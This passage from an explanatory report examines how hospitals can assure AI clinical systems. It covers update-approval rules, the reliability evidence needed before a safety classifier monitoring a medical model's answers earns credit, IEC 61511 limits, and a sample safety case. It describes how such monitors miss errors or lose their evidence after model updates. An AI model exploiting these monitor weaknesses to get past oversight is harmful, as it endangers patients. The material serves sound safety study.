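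2. *Clinical review* if it is barely above the minimum, or worse than a fixed reference by more than an agreed margin.
3. *Conditional approval* if the newest data have shifted slightly, or if a combined score for properties such as fairness is too low.
4. *Approve* if it passes every check, including being no worse than the previous version.

Separately, AEGIS raises an alarm about the version already in use if that version does badly on the newest patients, or if the data have shifted a lot. The simulation produced every outcome:

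| Round | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the version in use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Approve | No | All checks passed |
| 6 | Conditional approval | No | Minor shift in the data |
| 7 | Clinical review | No | Worse than the fixed reference |
| 8 | Approve | Yes | New version acceptable, but a major shift put the old one at risk |
| 9 | Approve | No | All checks passed |
| 10 | Reject | Yes | Sensitivity of 0.428, below the minimum of 0.65 |

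Keeping the alarm separate from the decision to install an update is the most valuable idea in the scheme. In round 10, rejecting the update protects nobody, because the version already in use is failing too. A procedure that covered only the install decision would leave that version running. The hospital needs a fallback that depends on neither version, such as returning to manual review.

The simulation shows that the rules work as designed, but not that the thresholds are right, and Afdideh and colleagues call them illustrative. A minimum sensitivity of 0.65 allows a model to miss up to 35% of cases, which might be tolerable for an early warning of sepsis but would be hard to defend for a check on overdoses.

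A hospital could apply the same rules to an output classifier. Suppose the reference sensitivity is 95%, the minimum is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. A new version then needs at least 93% to avoid clinical review. If the golden set contains 208 unsafe answers, the new version can miss at most 14. A version with a true sensitivity of 95% would still have about a 10% chance of going to clinical review, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would have about a 7% chance of avoiding it. AEGIS can also use confidence intervals instead of fixed cut-offs, which would be better with so few cases.

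The golden set is harder to transfer. Sepsis patients remain valid test cases when the model changes, but a golden set of the old clinical model's answers goes out of date. The hospital would have to store patient questions instead and pay clinicians to label the new model's answers before each decision, as with the sealed tests described earlier.

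## Whether a scored classifier can serve as a safety function

A safety function is a part of a system that people rely on to keep a particular hazard from causing harm. Engineers call the amount of reliance "credit". A hospital that gives a scored classifier credit might send out answers with less review, or accept a clinical model that makes more mistakes. Without credit, the classifier may still help, but the hospital has to make every other safety decision as if it weren't there.

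A sceptic can argue for giving it no credit in five steps:

1. A safety function needs evidence that limits how often it fails to control its hazard.
2. A deterministic check gets this evidence from its specification.
3. Nobody has a complete specification of unsafe clinical advice.
4. A classifier therefore has only statistical evidence.
5. Statistical evidence cannot reach the required level, and it stops applying when the system changes.

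Therefore, the sceptic concludes, the classifier earns no credit.

Much of this reasoning comes from research on dependable systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing is not enough, because engineers must also know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds that traditional software can meet this standard, but engineers have to treat a learned component as an untrusted black box and check it from outside.

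However, they do not draw the sceptic's conclusion. They expect that checking a language model will often require more AI, and call for AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

Any judgment that a classifier is "more reliable" than the model it checks has to weigh misses separately from false alarms. In the running example, the clinical model gives 100 unsafe answers in every 10,000, while the classifier gives 401 wrong verdicts (5 misses and 396 false alarms). The classifier makes about four times as many errors as the model, yet it cuts the number of unsafe answers released from 100 to 5.

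### Clinicians are trusted without proof

Hospitals let pharmacists check prescriptions without first measuring what share of errors each one misses, so it seems unfair to require a proven limit on software's failures before it can serve as a safeguard.

Lee and colleagues describe a safety argument that fits this objection. Developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than an existing human or automated process. Lee and colleagues warn that relying on this comparison weakens the safety argument, because nobody formally certified the existing process either.

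Pharmacists also offer assurance that a classifier does not. They have passed examinations and can phone the prescriber when something looks odd. They also do not all make the same mistakes, whereas a frozen classifier that scores a text wrongly will repeat the error at every hospital that installs it.

Comparing the classifier with pharmacists doesn't reduce the testing needed either. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of unsafe answers and pharmacists miss 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a hospital would need to test each on about 430 unsafe answers. To have the same chance of showing that the classifier misses no more than 10%, it would need to test only the classifier, on about 215.

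The premise that a safety function needs a limit on its failures therefore survives, although the limit can be relative to what clinicians achieve.

### Verified rules and the AI Clinician

A verified rule can still be wrong for the patient, as with the paracetamol ceiling, and this weakens the premise about specifications. A safety case for the AI Clinician is a good example. The AI Clinician is a research system for treating sepsis that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

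In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method associated with the University of York. AMLAS links the hazards of the whole system to safety requirements for its learned component. Developers test the component against these requirements, adjust it and test again.

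Using expert opinion and the literature, the researchers defined four unsafe actions. They then counted how often clinicians had taken each one in a database of intensive-care records:

| Unsafe action | Decision points where it was possible | Times clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
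| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low fluid volume | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

When blood pressure was low, clinicians took the "unsafe" action more than half the time. Some of these decisions may have been mistakes, but Festor and colleagues found the action was more common in less sick patients. They suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in those who were otherwise fairly well. They also note that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure.

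An engineer could verify code for all four rules in an afternoon. If a hospital had used the first rule to block decisions, it would have interrupted more than half of the decisions the hospital's clinicians made at that blood pressure. A proof limits how far the code can depart from the rule, but clinical data are needed to show how often the rule is wrong for patients, just as they are for a classifier. The rule has the advantage that a doctor can read it, spot the problem with brain injuries and add an exception.

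A deterministic rule is hard to improve on when its conditions are correct. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for the four unsafe actions. Clinicians took these actions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%), the original AI recommended them at 20,079, and the retrained AI recommended them at 18,929 (1.9%). A deterministic check with the same four conditions could have stopped all 18,929, because the researchers used those conditions to count them. The results come from past records, and the researchers call the approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself".

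Rules also miss most errors of reasoning. The four rules don't cover a moderately wrong dose, and the Duke supervisor's rules passed 5 answers out of 30 that a physician judged potentially harmful. For an overlooked stroke, the hospital may have to choose between a classifier and no automatic check. That is a strong reason to install the classifier, but it isn't evidence that the classifier works, so it can't justify credit.

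### Measuring misses without an agreed definition

The sceptic is right that unsafe clinical advice has no complete specification, and even a single number can be disputed. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) explains that doctors treating sepsis traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but that one target no longer seems appropriate for every patient.

Experts can't agree on a definition of an unsafe action, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of AI and clinicians over a range of blood-pressure cut-offs. The original AI took fewer unsafe actions than clinicians in three of the four scenarios at every cut-off. The difference was not statistically significant for patients with low blood pressure and signs of low fluid volume. The experts' disagreement doesn't matter if a result is the same under every reasonable definition.

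A hospital can test a classifier in the same way, by counting misses under a strict and a lenient definition of "unsafe" and claiming only the worse result. If the miss rates are 4% and 7%, it can claim 7%, after allowing for sampling error. If they are 0% and 71%, as in the earlier example based on AI scribes, the definition is too vague to support a useful claim.

The hospital could then define the hazard more narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its hazards and work out how much assurance each one requires. "Unsafe advice" may be impossible to define for a general chatbot, but a medication assistant could define overlooked emergencies separately, with a list of symptoms that always require urgent care. The classifier would still have to recognise these symptoms in a patient's own words, but clinicians could agree much more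 often on whether it had failed.

### What counts as evidence in Assurance 2.0

Having only statistical evidence would not disqualify a classifier under one of the strictest current approaches to safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) illustrate this approach with a case in which random tests support a reliability claim, and they note that some nuclear safety cases work this way.

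Assurance 2.0 has two main requirements. Each step of the argument should be deductive wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if the supporting claims are. The developers must also search for defeaters and deal with every one they find. Some doubt may remain, provided the developers have examined it and decided to accept it.

The evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is:

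weight = (*P*₁ − *P*₂) ÷ (*P*₁ + *P*₂)

Here *P*₁ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *P*₂ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a classifier catches all 59 unsafe answers in a test. The chance of this is 55% if its miss rate is 1%, and 4.8% if its miss rate is 5%. The weight in favour of 1% over 5% is (0.55 − 0.048) ÷ (0.55 + 0.048), or about 0.84. The maximum is 1, and a weight near 0 means that the evidence is about equally likely either way. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend judging weight informally instead of calculating it, but this example shows that a test can be strong evidence.

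A classifier's developer can also offer evidence other than test results. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues for a learned sensor combine real and simulated trials with evidence about the training data and the development process. For an output classifier, records might show that clinicians labelled omissions as well as wrong statements. This would address the concern that the classifier was never trained on omissions, but tests would still be needed to measure how many it misses.

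### The required level and the effect of updates

The acceptable miss rate depends on the severity of the harm and on who reads the answer. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's 5,200 unsafe answers a year, or 104, could cause serious injury, and that a classifier stops 90% of them. If patients read the answers directly and notice none of the errors, about 10 a year will mislead someone. If a pharmacist reads every answer first and catches 80% of the errors the classifier missed, about 2 a year will. For less serious errors, such as a missing reminder to take a tablet with food, a classifier that stops only half might be good enough.

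Statistical evidence can therefore reach the required level for many checks that only need to remove most of the errors, but not for checks against severe harms that nobody else will catch, because the test would take decades.

The sceptic has a stronger case about change. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a team that used the previous version of a system to validate its method for judging test results. The requirements have since changed slightly. Because the old evidence doesn't cover the changed requirements, it has zero weight unless the team has other information that connects the versions.

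Replacing the clinical model has a similar effect. The classifier caught all 59 of the old model's unsafe answers, but that result may be equally likely whether the classifier catches most of the new model's errors or few of them. If so, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are equal and the weight falls from 0.84 to zero. A hospital can deal with this if it controls when updates happen and tests each one before relying on the classifier again. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the hospital has no sound basis for giving the classifier credit.

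### The tenfold limit in process plants

IEC 61511, the safety standard for chemical plants, has long allowed limited credit for equipment that does not fully meet it. A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, flows and pressures in their normal range. Engineers do not usually build it to the standard, but it can still prevent accidents, so the standard lets them count it as a protection layer, within limits.

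The credit takes the form of a risk reduction factor. A factor of 10 means the layer fails at most one in ten times it has to act. The first edition, IEC (2003), required the factor for an ordinary control system to be below 10, and anyone claiming more than 10 had to design the system to the standard. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the standard's committees, reads the second edition's limit as "less than or equal to 10". That edition dates from 2016 and is still the one in the collection that IEC (2026) sells.

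Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through a tube. If the pump fails, the tube can overheat and burst. The control system can detect the low flow and turn the flame down, which can be credited with reducing the risk by a factor of up to 10. But if a faulty flow sensor causes the accident and the control system uses the same sensor to detect low flow, the control system gets no credit, because the fault that caused the danger also disabled the protection. Similarly, an allergy missing from the patient record could cause both an unsafe draft and the classifier's failure to flag it.

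The second edition also lets engineers claim at most two protection layers in the same control system for one accident scenario, for a total risk reduction factor of 100, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*. If a control-system failure started the sequence, they may claim only one. Marszal adds that a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails does not count as independent, because the two share components and undetected faults. A second copy of a classifier would not be independent for the same reason.

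#### How much credit the running example supports

A miss rate of 5% suggests that the classifier reduces unsafe answers twentyfold, from 100 a week to 5. If this rate came from a test with 5 misses in 100 unsafe answers, the upper end of the 95% interval would be 11.3%, which supports only about a ninefold reduction. With the tired reviewers from the earlier example, the reduction is only about sevenfold, even if the true miss rate is 5%.

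A hospital can feasibly test a claim that a classifier reduces unsafe answers tenfold. If the classifier misses no more than 5 of 103 unsafe answers, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10%. At a base rate of 1%, finding 103 unsafe answers requires labelling about 10,300 randomly sampled answers.

IEC 61511 alone does not justify crediting a medical classifier with a factor of 10. The standard was written for process plants, and even there, a low-credit layer must meet further conditions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, lists them in *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*. They include a "clear, precise and unambiguous specification of the safety function", independence from the control system where reasonably practicable, regular testing and control of changes.

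The specification is the hardest condition for a classifier to meet, because it has to describe the hazard. "Withhold every answer that fails to send a patient with one of these twelve symptoms to emergency care" does this, and so describes a safety function. "Withhold every draft that scores 0.01 or more" is precise, but it describes only the mechanism. The classifier will carry out the safety function imperfectly, so the test has to measure how often it fails.

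Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* reports that a voluntary US standard published in late 2025 sets out similar duties for layers with a factor of 10 or less. Angela Summers, one of the standard's co-chairs, says she has worked on cases where an ordinary interlock failed because someone had bypassed it or managed it badly, with real consequences. A hospital could make the same mistake by switching off a classifier during a busy week because of false alarms, while still counting on it in the safety case.

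### Four roles for a classifier

How much evidence a classifier needs depends on what the hospital would lose if it failed. The table compares four roles, using the medication assistant's figures:

| Role | Claim | Calibration needed | Labelled cases needed | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | The scores do not affect care | None | None before it starts | Staff begin to act on the scores |
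| Ordering cases for review | Reviewers see most unsafe answers sooner and still read every answer | None, if the ranking is good | About 100 unsafe answers | Reviewers skip or skim low-scoring answers |
| Blocking behind rules | The classifier stops at least 80% of the unsafe answers that pass the rules | Near the threshold, if the hospital sets it from harms | 100 unsafe answers that passed the rules, with at most 13 missed | A new clinical model, or a hazard missing from the test |
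| Sole barrier before an autonomous act | No more than one unsafe act in ten years, on average | At very low scores, if the system weighs risk against benefit | About 156,000 unsafe cases, with none missed | Any unlisted hazard or untested update |

**Recording only** is the natural place to start, because it produces the data that the other roles need. The danger is that people gradually begin to act on the scores. If a manager cuts the weekly audit in half because average scores have fallen, the hospital is relying on the classifier without having tested it.

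**Ordering cases for review** can be useful even when the scores are not true probabilities. In the running example, a reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring answers will see 95 of the 100 unsafe ones in the first 491, about 5% of the queue. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites a study of the sepsis warning system TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. Clinicians may have responded faster to some kinds of patient than to others, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

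This role is safe only if reviewers read every answer in the queue. If they run out of time after 5,000 answers one week and release the rest unread, the classifier becomes the only safeguard for those unread answers, even though nobody decided to rely on it alone.

A classifier used for **blocking behind rules** needs to be tested on the answers that the rules let through. Suppose the classifier alone would miss 5 of the 100 unsafe answers each week, and verified rules catch 50 of the 100, all of which the classifier would also have caught. The classifier's 5 misses are then among the remaining 50, so its miss rate in this role is 10% instead of 5%, and it adds a tenfold reduction instead of a twentyfold one, before any allowance for sampling error. A hospital that multiplied the rules' twofold reduction by the classifier's original twentyfold reduction would expect 2.5 unsafe answers a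 week to get through, but would get 5.

**Acting as the sole barrier** against a severe hazard would require far more evidence than anyone could collect. If the assistant changed prescriptions without asking anyone, and the hospital would tolerate one unsafe change in ten years, the classifier could miss only 1 in 52,000 unsafe drafts, given 5,200 such drafts a year. Testing that rate would take 30 years of the assistant's errors. The retinal screening device that FDA authorized also works without a specialist, but a patient it wrongly clears is due for another examination in a year, whereas a wrong prescription may cause harm the same day.

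A hospital can make this role more acceptable by limiting what the system can do. If the assistant may only move appointments or change a dose by a small amount within a verified limit, most errors will be mild enough that a much higher miss rate is tolerable. The verified limit then protects against severe harm.

### A safety case for blocking behind rules

A short version of the safety case for the third role could begin with this claim:

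> The classifier stops at least 80% of the unsafe medication answers that pass the rules, as long as the clinical model, rules, classifier, threshold and patient group are the same as those tested.

A miss rate of 20% gives a fivefold reduction, which is deliberately modest. Four supporting claims connect it to the evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test answers resemble future ones | A random sample of the current model's drafts that passed the rules | The supplier updates the model, or a children's ward starts using the assistant |
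| The labels are correct | Two clinicians label each answer without seeing its score, using a written definition that includes omissions, and a third settles disagreements | An audit finds a kind of harm that the definition leaves out |
| The classifier misses few enough | No more than 13 misses in 100 unsafe answers, with the threshold fixed beforehand | The developer used the same answers to choose the threshold |
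| The installed system works as it did in the test | Verified checks on the version and threshold, and a test showing that the system withholds the draft if the classifier crashes | Staff can switch the classifier off without anyone noticing |

Thirteen misses in 100 unsafe answers support a miss rate of at most 20% with 95% confidence. A classifier with a true miss rate of 10% would have an 88% chance of missing 13 or fewer. If 50 unsafe answers a week get past the rules, finding 100 of them would require labelling about 20,000 answers, which would take roughly 1,000 hours at three minutes each.

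The claim covers only the answers the classifier stops, so the hospital needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how many of those answers its reviewers wrongly approve.

To make the argument deductive, Assurance 2.0 would also require a side claim (a statement that closes a gap in the reasoning) that the table covers every way the test could mislead. Nobody can prove this, so the hospital should record it as a remaining doubt, keep auditing a random sample of released answers, and name in the safety case the person who accepted the doubt.

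Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. If an audit finds that the classifier has missed 20 of 50 unsafe answers, the finding is a rebutting defeater, which is direct evidence that the claim is false. The hospital should withdraw the credit and find out what went wrong. A model update is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to believe the claim without showing that it is false. The classifier can stay on after the update, but its risk reduction factor goes back to 1, and a pharmacist reads every answer before release until the new model has passed the test.
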